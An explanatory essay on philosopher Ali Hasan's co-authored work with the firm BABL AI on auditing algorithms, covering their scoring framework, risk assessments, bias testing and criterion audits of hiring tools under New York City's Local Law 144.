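# Ali Hasan on the Epistemology and Ethics of Algorithmic Auditing

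## Ali Hasan, BABL AI and the kinds of algorithm review

Ali Hasan is a philosopher at the University of Iowa whose main field is epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Since about 2018 Hasan has also worked on algorithm auditing, the independent review of computer systems that score, rank or sort people. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, lenders to judge borrowers, landlords to choose tenants and schools to grade essays. After public scandals over biased results and misused data, researchers and public bodies called for audits of these systems. In November 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion.

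These calls came before there was any agreement on what an audit is, who may do one, or what anyone may conclude from the result. Hasan has contributed to the subject mainly through three co-written papers. *The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) sets out a way of scoring an algorithm's ethical performance. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (2022), Hasan, Brown and colleagues described the risk reviews they had carried out for clients. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for independent audits against published criteria. All three papers came out of BABL AI, an Iowa City company that reviews algorithms.

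### Hasan and BABL AI

Hasan earned a PhD at the University of Washington, and in 2026 the University of Iowa listed Hasan as an associate professor and chair of its philosophy department. Most of Hasan's published work is unrelated to computers. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch includes a 2017 book, *A Critical Introduction to Epistemology of Perception*, and several papers on foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs and that all other justified beliefs rest on them. It also includes a 2017 chapter on abductive inference, or inference to the best explanation, in which a person accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Hasan has continued this work alongside the auditing. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a 2025 essay on the structure of justification and a 2026 critique of "phenomenal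 explanationism", a theory that ties justification to what best explains how things seem to a person.

Hasan brought the same concerns to chatbots in *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?*, a 2024 essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association. He argues that users are mistaken when they naturally infer from a chatbot's fluent and relevant answers that it understands their questions, though he grants that the inference is in a way quite rational. The program predicts which text is likely to follow, and because its developers trained it on coherent writing, it sounds trustworthy even where the content deserves no trust. The essay is not about audits, but auditors face the same difficulty, because a reliable system and an unreliable one can look alike from outside.

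Shea Brown, then a professor of astrophysics at Iowa, started BABL AI in 2018 as a side job. Brown recalled this in a podcast conversation with Ehsan, shortly after giving notice at the university to run the firm full-time. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at Iowa, is co-founder and chief ethics officer, and Hasan is a senior advisor, according to BABL AI's *About Us*.

When Brown, Davidovic and Hasan first faced the prospect of doing an "audit", they had no clear idea of what one was, Brown wrote three years later in *Algorithm Auditing Framework* (2021). They found plenty of principles and proposals, but no framework they could apply without improvising, so they wrote their own and tried it out for three years before publishing it. Brown gave more exact reasons in a post for the journal that published the result, *The Algorithm Audit* (2021). Existing impact assessments were too general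 to apply without further guidance, other proposals dealt only with technical notions of bias or transparency, and a reviewer who improvised the method might miss some harms. The last worry is epistemological, because an improvised review that finds no harm is poor evidence that there is none.

BABL AI's *AI Audits* lists the reviews the firm now sells: bias audits under New York's hiring law, audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (which governs online platforms), certification under ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for how an organisation manages AI), and "readiness" audits for companies preparing for the EU AI Act. In a New York audit, the client answers preliminary questions and submits documents. The auditors check these against the firm's criteria and, if needed, ask for more evidence or interview staff. BABL AI says the audit takes two to three weeks on average once the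 documents are in. The firm installs nothing on the client's systems. According to BABL AI's case study on hiring tools for the UK government's website, the result is "Pass", "Minor Remediations" or "Fail".

### Evidence, systems and stakeholders

An epistemologist studying algorithm review will want to know what evidence would justify a claim that a system is fair, safe or lawful, and who may rely on that claim. The three papers do not frame their subject this way, so reading them as answers to that question is a reconstruction, though it fits the papers' requirements for reviewers.

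Different claims require different evidence. Figures showing that a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates support one claim about fairness. They provide little evidence about whether recruiters understand the tool's scores, and they do not establish whether the employer has published everything the law requires. The people with the most at stake also tend to have the least access to the evidence. A rejected applicant cannot inspect the test data or question the developers, and so has to rely on someone else's account.

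Hasan and colleagues regard explainability as relevant to judging an algorithm's accuracy, but not always necessary. In their view, if testers have verified that an algorithm diagnoses a disease very reliably, doctors may sometimes be justified in using it even though no one can say how it reaches a given answer. Because verification can sometimes substitute for explanation on this view, it matters a great deal who did the verifying and for whom.

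In the broadest sense, an algorithm is any set of instructions for solving a problem. In their 2022 paper, Hasan and colleagues narrow the word to instructions that a computer carries out. The systems they assessed all relied to some extent on machine learning, in which a program builds and revises a model using large amounts of data. Brown and colleagues had used the word more broadly, to include the way people gather the input data, the mathematical function itself, and the decisions that people or machines make based on its output. This larger whole is usually called a socio-technical system. Hasan and colleagues distinguish the two terms, but they hold that the socio-technical system, and not merely the algorithm, is "the proper object of assessment".

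Brown and colleagues give the example of software that scores rental applications and automatically rejects those below a cutoff. A reviewer who studied only the scoring formula would miss how someone chose and justified the cutoff, and whether changing it slightly would affect richer and poorer applicants differently. With a loan tool, the harm may come less from a biased formula than from how a loan officer uses the score. Technically identical algorithms can therefore get very different audit results, so evidence that a tool works fairly for one employer is at best partial evidence that it will work fairly for another.

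A stakeholder is anyone whose rights or interests the system could affect. For a hiring tool, this includes the applicants, the recruiters, the employer, the vendor, the regulator and society. Brown and colleagues warn against treating any of these groups as uniform, since the same tool may affect applicants very differently depending on their race, gender, religion or sexual orientation. An average over all applicants can hide harm to particular groups of them.

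### Audit, assurance and assessment

Hasan and colleagues sort reviews by who they are for, how independent the reviewer is, and what form the result takes. The same tool, such as software that reads résumés and ranks job candidates, could go through each of their three kinds of review.

Suppose the employer hires consultants to find out what could go wrong. They talk to the developers, to recruiters and to past applicants, and discover that the ranking gives weight to school names and hobbies, which can stand in for race or class. They report the possible harms in order of seriousness and advise the employer on what to change. In this kind of review, called an assessment, the employer is the client, and the reviewers are not independent of it and give advice rather than a pass or fail. An in-house team could do the same job.

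In an audit, the reviewer examines the employer's tool on behalf of a third party outside the company, such as the public or the users, who can't examine it themselves. The auditor applies transparent rules or laws and determines whether the tool complies. Advising on how to improve the ranking is not part of the auditor's job.

In the 2022 paper, an assurance has the same three parties and the same independence, but the result may be a score, a grade or a verdict in words. The reviewer might measure the hiring tool against the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Such principles are "soft law", meaning they are not legally binding, and Hasan and colleagues concede that reviewers can find them harder to apply objectively and consistently.

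The 2022 paper credits the scheme to Carrier and Brown's *Taxonomy* (2021), a short guide from the charity ForHumanity, which drafts audit rules for AI. Carrier and Brown borrowed it from financial auditing, where the distinctions matter legally and commercially. Their auditors and assurers must hold certificates, and they are liable to the people who rely on the report if they falsely declare a system compliant. Carrier and Brown cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm effectively bankrupted by liability for its audits of Enron and WorldCom. Advisers do not declare systems compliant, so they carry no comparable liability. To be independent in Carrier and Brown's sense, an auditor may accept the audit fee from the company under audit but no other money, and ForHumanity's licences forbid a firm to audit and advise the same organisation within twelve months. By this standard, they thought,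 most AI reviews called audits in early 2021 were assessments or consulting at best.

Hasan and colleagues think an assessment has some advantages over an audit. In an assessment, consultants who work for the company can look for harms that no rule covers, fit the review to the product and its setting, and stay to help with repairs. Staff may also be more open with an adviser than with an examiner. In 2022 there was also a practical reason to rely on assessments, because auditors had few laws or settled criteria for algorithms to apply. However, an assessment, even a published one, cannot give outsiders as much confidence in its independence and objectivity as an audit can. A rejected applicant may therefore have less reason to trust an assessment, even though it may be better placed to uncover problems than an audit, which covers only what its criteria include.

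Journalists and campaigners sometimes test a system without the owner's cooperation, and many researchers call this auditing too. These testers are independent, and Lam and colleagues accept that their work can expose flaws and shame companies into fixing them. But Lam and colleagues do not count it as an audit in the conventional sense, because the testers lack formal access to the system. An outside test may prove that a hiring tool treats one group badly, but it is much less able to establish that the tool meets every requirement of a law, because some of the evidence is in the company's files.

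The categories are easier to define than to apply. Hasan and colleagues' examples of audits include the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a US bill that would require companies to perform and disclose impact assessments. If a company does this for itself, the paper's own definition makes it an assessment rather than an audit. Their examples also include the EU AI Act, which gives no guidelines on independence, as Lam and colleagues later observed. Some of BABL AI's services are also hard to classify. Its readiness "audit" for the AI Act ends in recommendations and corrective actions for the client, so the 2022 scheme would class it as an assessment. A hiring-tool audit with three possible results fits the scheme's graded assurance about as well as its binary audit.

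### Changing terms and shared authorship

The meanings of "audit" and "assurance" differ across the three papers.

| Paper | Hasan's place | "Audit" | "Assurance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2021 | Third of three authors | Any ethical assessment of an algorithm's negative effects on stakeholders, whoever it is for | Not defined |
| Hasan and colleagues, 2022 | First of five | An independent review against transparent rules or laws, with a binary result | An independent review whose result may be a grade or a description |
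| Lam and colleagues, 2024 | Last of six | In the proposed form, an independent external evaluation that must reach a stated outcome | The justified confidence that such an audit gives outsiders |

The change in terminology between 2021 and 2022 is the one most likely to mislead. The later paper defines "ethical risk assessment" in almost the same words that the earlier one used for "ethical algorithm audit". The activity is much the same, but the authors no longer call it an audit. By 2024, "assurance" had changed from a kind of review to the purpose of one. The meaning of "internal audit" also varies. Carrier and Brown count it as independent, whereas Lam and colleagues treat it as a form of self-assessment.

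The order of names also limits what anyone can attribute to Hasan alone. Brown and Davidovic are listed before Hasan on the 2021 paper. Hasan is listed first on the 2022 paper, followed by Brown, Davidovic, Benjamin Lange and Mitt Regan. The 2024 paper lists Khoa Lam, Lange and Borhane Blili-Hamelin as equal first contributors, then Davidovic, Brown and Hasan. All of them work for the firm that sells the audits the paper describes. None of the papers credits particular arguments to particular authors, so each paper's claims belong to all its authors, even when Hasan is listed first.

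## 2018 to 2022: scoring an algorithm and assessing its risks

### The 2021 scoring framework

An auditor who follows the framework that Brown and colleagues published in January 2021 first establishes what the audit is for. A regulator might want to know whether a bank's lending algorithm meets federal housing rules. A vendor or buyer might want to find and reduce ethical and reputational risks, and members of the public might want a general judgement before they vote, invest or deal with a company. The auditor then describes the context: who deploys the algorithm, what they take its purpose to be, how they use its outputs, whether a person can intervene, how often developers update it, and how well the training data represent the people it will score. The auditor also describes harms that human decision-makers already cause in the same job, since an algorithm that assists or replaces them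 may continue those harms.

Next the auditor lists the stakeholders and their interests. For software that grades essays, the stakeholders are the students, parents, teachers, school, vendor, any education regulator and society. The auditor includes every interest that the software might plausibly affect, and assesses later how much it affects each one.

Only then does the auditor turn to the algorithm itself and score it on 13 metrics, which the authors sort into five categories.

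| Category | Metric | What the auditor wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Societal bias | Does it favour or disadvantage groups in ways that reflect bias in society? |
| | Statistical bias | Do its estimates differ systematically from the true values? |
| Effectiveness | Accuracy | How often is it right, and is it as good as promised? |
| | Stability and repeatability | Do trivial changes to the input alter the output? |
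| | Efficiency of data use | Does it use irrelevant data, or more computation than it needs? |
| Transparency | Architecture | Can stakeholders learn how it is built? |
| | Explainability | Can anyone tell why it gave a particular output? |
| | Use | Do people know that someone is using it on them? |
| | Data use and collection | Do people know what data it gathers, and why? |
| Direct impacts | Potential for misuse and abuse | Could someone turn it to harmful ends? |
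| | Infringement of legal rights | Does using it at all violate someone's rights? |
| Security and access | Use of the algorithm | Who can operate it? |
| | Data | How secure are its data and the inferences it draws? |

Statistical bias can affect everyone equally, as when a credit model scores all borrowers too low, but societal bias always advantages or disadvantages a group. Smartphone data, for instance, overrepresent people who can afford a smartphone, so an algorithm that relies on such data may favour the preferences of the better-off. The auditor can give each score as a number from 1 to 5, a word such as "bad" or "good", or a written account. The authors consider a written account, supplemented by test figures, the most informative.

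The relevancy matrix links these scores to people's interests. For each interest and each metric, the auditor judges how much poor performance on that metric would threaten that interest. The authors illustrate this with a fictitious essay grader, using two student interests and two metrics.

| Student's interest | Relevance of societal bias | Relevance of transparency of data use and collection |
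|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium |

Privacy depends heavily on whether students know and consent to what happens to their data, but little on whether the grading algorithm is biased against poorer students. Societal bias is highly relevant to non-discrimination, and transparency of data use is rated medium because the vendor might use students' essays to update the algorithm, which could compound an existing bias.

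None of these values depends on how well the grader performs. The auditor considers performance last, pairing each metric's score with its relevance and looking for low scores on highly relevant metrics. The paper assigns no scores to its essay grader, but suppose it did badly on both metrics. The bias result would then raise a flag for non-discrimination but not for privacy, and the transparency result would raise one for privacy. The transparency result would also be of medium relevance to non-discrimination. A regulator following the paper's advice would ignore that result for non-discrimination, because it would look only for low scores on highly relevant metrics, within the interests it may lawfully regulate. Someone deciding whether to protest against the software could reasonably count it.

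### Problems with the scoring

The authors want auditors to score the metrics without regard to stakeholder interests and, as far as possible, independently of one another. Brown explained that separating description from moral judgement forces the auditor to think explicitly about each stakeholder. It also lets separate teams do the two jobs and reuse each other's work, and makes circular reasoning and double-counting easier to spot. Otherwise, an auditor who already believes that a grading algorithm wrongs poor students might let that belief influence the bias score, then cite the score as evidence for it.

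Two of the 13 metrics, potential for abuse and infringement of rights, break the rule, as Hasan and his co-authors admit. Judging either one requires considering people's interests and looking beyond the algorithm's stated purpose. They keep both metrics because these catch some of the most blatant wrongs, such as openly discriminatory systems and some autonomous weapons. The separation is also less clean for other metrics than they acknowledge. To score efficiency of data use, the auditor asks whether a simpler and more explainable algorithm would suffice, so the score depends partly on explainability. The transparency metrics concern what stakeholders know, so the auditor must first decide who the stakeholders are.

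A more practical difficulty is that the paper contains no scoring rubrics. The authors say that every kind of score requires a standardised rubric, but they leave writing the rubrics to later work. Without one, two competent auditors could score the same gap between rich and poor students as 2 and 4. The authors also hold that a genuine audit must be consistent and repeatable. By that standard the framework is unfinished, and they call it a sketch that needs more development before anyone can implement it.

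They also give no rule for combining scores, though they suggest that industries with narrow uses, such as credit scoring, might want to rate algorithms against each other. The choice of rule can change which algorithm ranks higher. Suppose one tool scores 1 and 5 on two equally relevant metrics, and a rival scores 2 and 3. The first has the higher average (3 against 2.5), but the second has the higher minimum. If the first metric protects applicants from discrimination and the second protects the employer from wasted effort, averaging lets the employer's gain make up for the applicants' loss. Hasan and his coauthors avoid this by reporting each pair separately, but this leaves readers without an overall verdict.

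### Ranking harms in the 2022 assessments

In their 2022 paper, Hasan and colleagues described how they had reviewed clients' systems over the previous four years. They start from possible harms and work back to the features of the system that cause them. They use the term "risk" rather than "impact" because "impact" suggests harm that has already happened. They also use "harm" broadly enough to include unfair treatment that leaves nobody worse off. For example, if a tool rejects an applicant for a discriminatory reason, the applicant is harmed even if they would not have got the job anyway.

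In the first stage, identification, the assessors read academic work on similar technology and media reports of users' complaints, and talk to customers, designers, developers and support staff. They list as wide a range of harms as they can before judging which are serious, so that they do not discard an important one unexamined. They pay most attention to the people the system is used on, who usually face the largest and most direct risks, but they also look for separate risks to others. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2025) sees a similar advantage in open-ended exploration, which can turn up unforeseen problems, whereas a predefined list of harms helps to ensure that reviewers cover the basic ones. The 2021 metrics are closer to a predefined list.

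In the second stage, the assessors prioritise the risks. They trace each harm to the feature that mainly drives it and ask whether the system needs that feature. If it doesn't, the client may be able to remove the risk easily. They then multiply the magnitude of the harm by its likelihood to get an expected risk, and do the same for the closest alternative that uses no AI.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs, and the assessors rate the severity of a wrongful rejection at 6 out of 10. A screening tool wrongly rejects 5% of them, and the human screeners it would replace wrongly reject 8%. The expected harm per applicant is 6 × 0.05 = 0.30 with the tool and 6 × 0.08 = 0.48 with the humans, so the tool looks better. But suppose also that a fifth of the applicants belong to one ethnic group, and the tool wrongly rejects 12% of that group, while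 the humans wrongly reject 8% of every group.

| Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected by the tool | Expected harm, tool | Wrongly rejected by humans | Expected harm, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group (200) | 24 (12%) | 0.72 | 16 (8%) | 0.48 |
| Everyone else (800) | 26 (3.25%) | 0.195 | 64 (8%) | 0.48 |
| All (1,000) | 50 (5%) | 0.30 | 80 (8%) | 0.48 |

The tool wrongly rejects 30 fewer people overall than human screeners do, but the group fares worse with it. Hasan and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which might hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. If the remaining accidents fell disproportionately on people of colour, assessors should still treat the harm as significant. Hasan and colleagues do not say how to weigh less total harm against a worse distribution of it, but their method has the employer look for the cause. If the tool is penalising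 hobbies or school names that have no bearing on the job, the employer may not have to choose between fewer wrongful rejections and a fairer distribution of them.

The severity figure cancels out when the tool is compared with the human screeners. The tool's expected harm is five-eighths of theirs whether a wrongful rejection counts as 6 or 2. But severity can change how different harms rank. If the tool also exposed private details of 20% of applicants, that harm would score 0.20 at a severity of 1, below wrongful rejection, and 0.40 at a severity of 2, above it. The 2022 paper gives no scale for judging severity, so the 2021 paper's lack of rubrics remains a problem.

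### Testing for bias

A bias assessment is the technical part of the review, and Hasan and colleagues insist that the risk assessment come first. Assessors can't test for everything, so they have to choose which groups to compare, which errors to count and which data to use, and each choice depends on which harms they fear. For most jobs, a high rate of false negatives (qualified people the tool rejects) is unfair to applicants and bad for the employer. For surgeons or engineers, a high rate of false positives may be the greater danger. A comparatively high false-negative rate for people of colour would be especially worrying, and an overall rate would not show it, as in the invented example.

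The assessors then use the test results to revise the risk assessment. In the example, they might have ranked wrongful rejection by the 5% average before testing. The 12% figure would move it up the list and change their advice. But once the assessors and the client agree on which tests to run, they fix the scope, which is meant to preserve some independence. A surprising result therefore can't add new tests to that round, and a harm that nobody thought of beforehand is likely to stay untested.

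All of this requires an independent way of establishing the right answers, which people in machine learning call ground truth. To find out how reliably an algorithm detects a disease, testers must know by other means which patients have it. Calculating the error rates in the hiring example requires knowing which applicants were qualified, which is harder to establish. Hasan and colleagues remark that finding an unbiased way to judge this is "no trivial matter". If the testers took past hiring decisions as the truth, a tool that copied the prejudices of past recruiters would score well.

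Testers also need to know who belongs to which group. The authors hold that race and gender are in some sense socially constructed but not arbitrary, so labels can be wrong. They think people are usually best placed to label themselves, but asking them carries risks. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* warns that companies may put people in the wrong category or use their data in ways those people did not expect, and that marginalised groups bear these harms most acutely.

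The test data should also resemble the conditions of use, as a dispute over Proctorio illustrates. The company's software watches students through their webcams during exams. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Akash Satheesan found that Proctorio's face detection looked and performed identically to an open-source program, OpenCV. Satheesan then tested OpenCV on a set of diverse faces, and it failed to detect Black faces more than half the time. Proctorio replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that its auditors, whom it did not name, had "found no measurable bias". It objected that the test set, FairFace, includes children, cartoons and altered photographs but no webcam images. If that is right, the test is weak evidence of how the software performs in exams, but the objection doesn't show that the software works equally well for everyone.

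BABL AI later faced the same problem as an auditor. HackerRank, which runs online tests for job candidates, had no self-declared demographic data for a system that checks webcam images, so it used FairFace, whose labels come from human annotators. The system flagged almost no photos in any group, and it passed the audit. In *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)*, Brown (2024) cautioned that the amount and quality of the test data limited what anyone could conclude.

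Hasan and colleagues prefer to test a hiring tool with real résumés, because invented ones may differ from them in subtle ways. Small vendors often lack enough real résumés with demographic labels, so testers may have to create data to check for the particular failures they fear. When a dataset is small, removing even a few résumés can also distort the results. Suppose the testers in the invented example have résumés from only 50 qualified members of the disadvantaged group, and the tool wrongly rejects six, or 12%. If someone dropped two of those six as atypical, the rate would fall to four in 48, about 8%, and the group's disadvantage compared with human screening would almost disappear. Ideally, therefore, one group should assemble the data and another should run the tests. Hasan and colleagues had too small a team for that, so they deliberated over the dataset, approved it and finalized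 it before testing. They could change it afterwards only by repeating the deliberation and documenting it.

### Reliability without explanation

Some systems are very hard to explain, and the available explanations are often approximate, idealised or partial. Hasan and colleagues think verified reliability can sometimes justify using such a system anyway, as when doctors rely on a diagnostic algorithm.

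The argument resembles reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, but it also requires someone to have checked that the process is reliable, which gives the doctor a reason to trust the result. Checking requires ground truth, so the argument is stronger for diagnosis, where a biopsy may settle the matter, than for hiring, where the right answer is disputed. A track record is also evidence mainly about cases like those tested. An algorithm that had learned to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of the disease could do well in that hospital and fail in the next, and an explanation might expose the mistake before it harmed a patient.

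People may also want explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A court may need one, as may anyone trying to establish who is responsible for a harmful decision. Hearing that the tool is right 95% of the time does little to help a rejected applicant who wants to appeal. The authors recognise these demands and advise organisations to err on the side of openness, at least towards the experts who build and run the system. They are more doubtful about technical disclosure to the public, which could confuse users or help people game the system. In their experience, harm to users often came from misunderstandings that clear communication at the right moment would have prevented. For such cases they recommend plain information and staff training, since a more accurate algorithm would not help.

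### From audit to assessment

Under the 2022 definitions, what Hasan and colleagues had earlier called an audit is closer to an assessment, because vendors could use it on their own products and its written findings could suggest repairs. Hasan and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as an example of an assessment, and Lam and colleagues later listed both papers among "qualitative assessments of risks or impacts". Part of the earlier claim still holds, because a regulator could use the scores to check a system against the law. But Hasan and colleagues no longer call every such review an audit, which had suggested that it offers outsiders an independent judgement.

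In a letter to six US senators, Proctorio (2021) reported that BABL AI had begun work in September 2020 on the second version of Proctorio's face detection, and cited the scoring framework as BABL AI's proposed methodology. BABL AI was to advise on the algorithm's development, audit the final version and provide an impact assessment. The letter called BABL AI independent, but under the twelve-month rule that Carrier and Brown published a month later, the planned review would be an assessment rather than an audit, however carefully BABL AI carried it out.

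Hasan and colleagues then argued that assessments by hired advisers were "currently the primary mechanisms" for examining the social effects of AI systems. This was a fair description, since auditors had few settled criteria in 2022. They also expected assessments to stay useful once audits became routine, because assessors can discover harms that later audit criteria ought to cover. By their own account, however, the client helps to set an assessment's scope, agrees to any new tests and has a say in what becomes public. They warn that without serious commitment from the client, the advice "may come to nothing". They also concede that an assessment reassures outsiders less than an audit does, and the client's control helps to explain why. The paper draws on their work for BABL AI, which sells assessments, as they disclose.

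Confidentiality agreements make the method harder to judge. The examples in the 2022 paper are invented, though the authors say their central features and lessons come from real assessments. Readers cannot check which harms the team found, which it missed, or whether any client changed its product as a result. The 2021 paper also uses an invented example, so neither paper contains evidence that the method finds more harms than a rival method or an experienced reviewer working without a set method. Such evidence is commonly missing in the field. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) still lists empirical evidence of usability and effectiveness among the critical needs of AI evaluation.

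## 2022 to 2024: auditing hiring tools against published criteria

BABL AI began auditing hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144 in 2022. The city specified only some calculations and left much of the procedure to auditors, so the firm wrote its own criteria. Lam and colleagues published these criteria in 2024 as part of a general framework for independent audits, using the New York law as the worked example.

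### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies in the city to screen candidates for a job or promotion with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must at least test the tool's disparate impact, meaning whether the tool favours some groups over others by sex, race or ethnicity. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

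The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted its final rule in April 2023 and began enforcing the law that July. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached by other means. A résumé score that counts as much as a recruiter's rating therefore seems to fall outside the law. The rule disqualifies auditors who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and those who work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either during the audit. It does not require auditors to demonstrate competence. In a published comment, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, urged the city to establish standards for auditors, but the city does not even keep a list of approved ones.

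The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. If a tool decides who advances, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor does the same with scoring rates, the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The rule requires separate ratios for the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two.

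An example in the rule shows why combinations of sex and race or ethnicity matter. A résumé screener selects 48% of men and 47% of women, and no racial or ethnic group has a ratio below 0.84. But Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789, measured against white men. Only 17 of these women applied, and the tool selected seven. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because they make up less than 2% of the sample, the rule allows the auditor to leave out their ratio if the summary gives the number who applied, their selection rate and the reason for the omission.

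Auditors must normally use historical data, which are records of the tool's use by one or more employers. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, auditors may use test data if they explain where it came from. The city has not defined "statistically significant". DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also prohibits inferring a candidate's missing demographic details. Lam and colleagues report that officials later suggested an exception for test data.

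According to DCWP, Local Law 144 does not require employers to take "any specific actions based on the results" of an audit, even if the audit seems to show a disparate impact. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and comply fully with the law. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

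### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues propose a criterion audit, in which an independent outside auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other standard. The auditor works from a list of observable or verifiable criteria, and the system complies only if it meets all of them. A good result on one criterion therefore can't make up for a bad one on another, although it could with the 2021 scores. But a system that narrowly misses one criterion gets the same failing verdict as a system that misses ten.

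The authors set four conditions for such an audit:

- The criteria are standardised and public, so that readers know what a pass means.
- The audit measures compliance with a law or standard, which keeps its scope narrow enough for comparison with other audits.
- The auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and answer to professional rules on ethics and quality.
- The results are public, at least in a restricted form that protects security and trade secrets.

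The third condition was largely unmet in 2024. Hasan and his co-authors concede that algorithm auditors mostly learned on the job, and BABL AI's website hosts one of the three training programmes they cite.

Publication is meant to address a worry drawn from the accounting scholar Michael Power. If nobody can inspect an audit, the public has merely transferred its trust from the company to the auditor, and someone must audit the auditor. Foundationalism answers a similar regress, in which each belief needs another to justify it, though the paper doesn't draw the parallel. Publication is a practical but partial remedy, because readers who have the criteria and results can check some of the auditor's reasoning, but not the confidential evidence behind it.

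The audit has five steps. Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants. In the first step, scoping, the auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the software works and whether anyone has tested it for bias. Next, the vendor submits documents as evidence that it meets each criterion. The auditor reviews them, asks for more where the evidence is thin, and forms a preliminary opinion.

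In the third step, the auditor verifies the evidence. The auditor might read internal messages to confirm that a committee discussed a risk when the vendor says it did, or watch an analyst rerun the bias calculation. In the fourth step, the auditor publishes a report with the finding on each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The vendor may see the report before publication, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions. Finally, the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

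BABL AI has since described the last stage differently. In July 2025 it audited Harver's Soft Skills Platform, a set of games that measure candidates' behavioural traits. According to the audit report, reproduced in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, if a system passes, the auditor writes a report and certifies the system. The document does not mention a report for systems that fail. If auditors publish only passes, readers cannot tell how often systems fail, so a pass is harder to interpret.

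### Testing the tool or checking the evidence

An auditor can establish the facts in two ways. In direct assessment, the auditor gets access to the model, or to the people it affects, and runs the tests. In indirect verification, the company tests its own system, and the auditor judges whether the tests were good enough and the reported results are true. The framework allows either method or a mixture of the two, but its five steps and its New York criteria assume indirect verification.

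Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification partly because it is efficient. Some companies run hundreds of algorithms, and an internal audit team may already have produced much of the evidence. They also think it helps auditors stay independent, because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge how rigorous those tests were. They accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

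The point about distance is fair, but indirect verification lets the company choose the dataset, the cutoff score and the outcome that counts as success. The company could try several combinations and submit the one with the best ratios. The criteria require it to justify its choices, and a good auditor would question an odd one, but the auditor might never learn of the discarded results.

The city's guidance also fits direct assessment better. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) tells auditors that a business using or developing a tool cannot conduct its bias audit, and the department's published answers require the auditor's evaluation to include the calculations. In the 2025 audit, Harver did the testing, while BABL AI interviewed staff, inspected samples of the data and watched selected parts of the analysis. An auditor who checks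 the vendor's ratios has arguably included them in the evaluation, but candidates still read figures that the vendor calculated and the auditor vouched for.

### The comparison with financial auditing

Financial auditors work in much the same way. A company prepares its own accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they are free from material misstatement. Lam and colleagues adapt both this role and the qualifications it requires. Auditors need to know data science to check bias figures, and need a background in ethics or sociology to check a risk assessment. They also need professional ethics and training in audit procedure and quality control. Without that training, a good statistician might recalculate every ratio correctly but not ask where the data came from. Lam and colleagues stress procedure because they found little discussion of what algorithm auditors should know.

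The auditor has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, appropriate and free of material misstatement. In accounting, evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is relevant and reliable. According to BABL AI's report on Harver, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence stakeholders' decisions.

If a vendor submits records of only 40 applicants, the evidence is probably insufficient, because a test on so few people could easily miss a real difference. If it submits 40,000 records from warehouse hiring for a tool that an employer will use to screen nurses, there is plenty of evidence, but it may not be appropriate. The city does not require pooled records to come from the same type of job, so the auditor's criteria are stricter here. If the vendor has quietly deleted the records of some rejected women as "incomplete applications",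 and restoring them would lower the impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.75, the misstatement is material.

BABL AI's audit reports borrow heavily from accounting. The Harver report follows a US standard on audit evidence and an international one on assurance reports, and takes its definition of independence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law passed after Enron. It opens with a letter that separates the company's responsibilities from the auditor's and offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. In the letter, BABL AI also acknowledges that algorithm auditing has no generally accepted standards. The comparison with accounting is weakest here, because financial auditors apply standards that independent bodies maintain, whereas BABL AI derived its New York criteria itself, from the law and its own experience. There is also little to stop companies from shopping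 for a lenient auditor.

### The New York criteria

The 2024 paper has 14 criteria for New York, in three parts.

| Part | What the company must show | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact (8 criteria) | Which tool, data, groups and outcomes it analysed, and why; the impact ratios, their uncertainty and statistical significance | The ratios and a description of the data, yes; the uncertainty figures, significance tests and most of the justifications, no |
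| Governance (3 criteria) | That a committee or person is accountable for bias risks, can influence the product and has carried out defined duties | No |
| Risk assessment (3 criteria) | That it has identified bias risks within the past year and evaluated them from several stakeholders' points of view | No |

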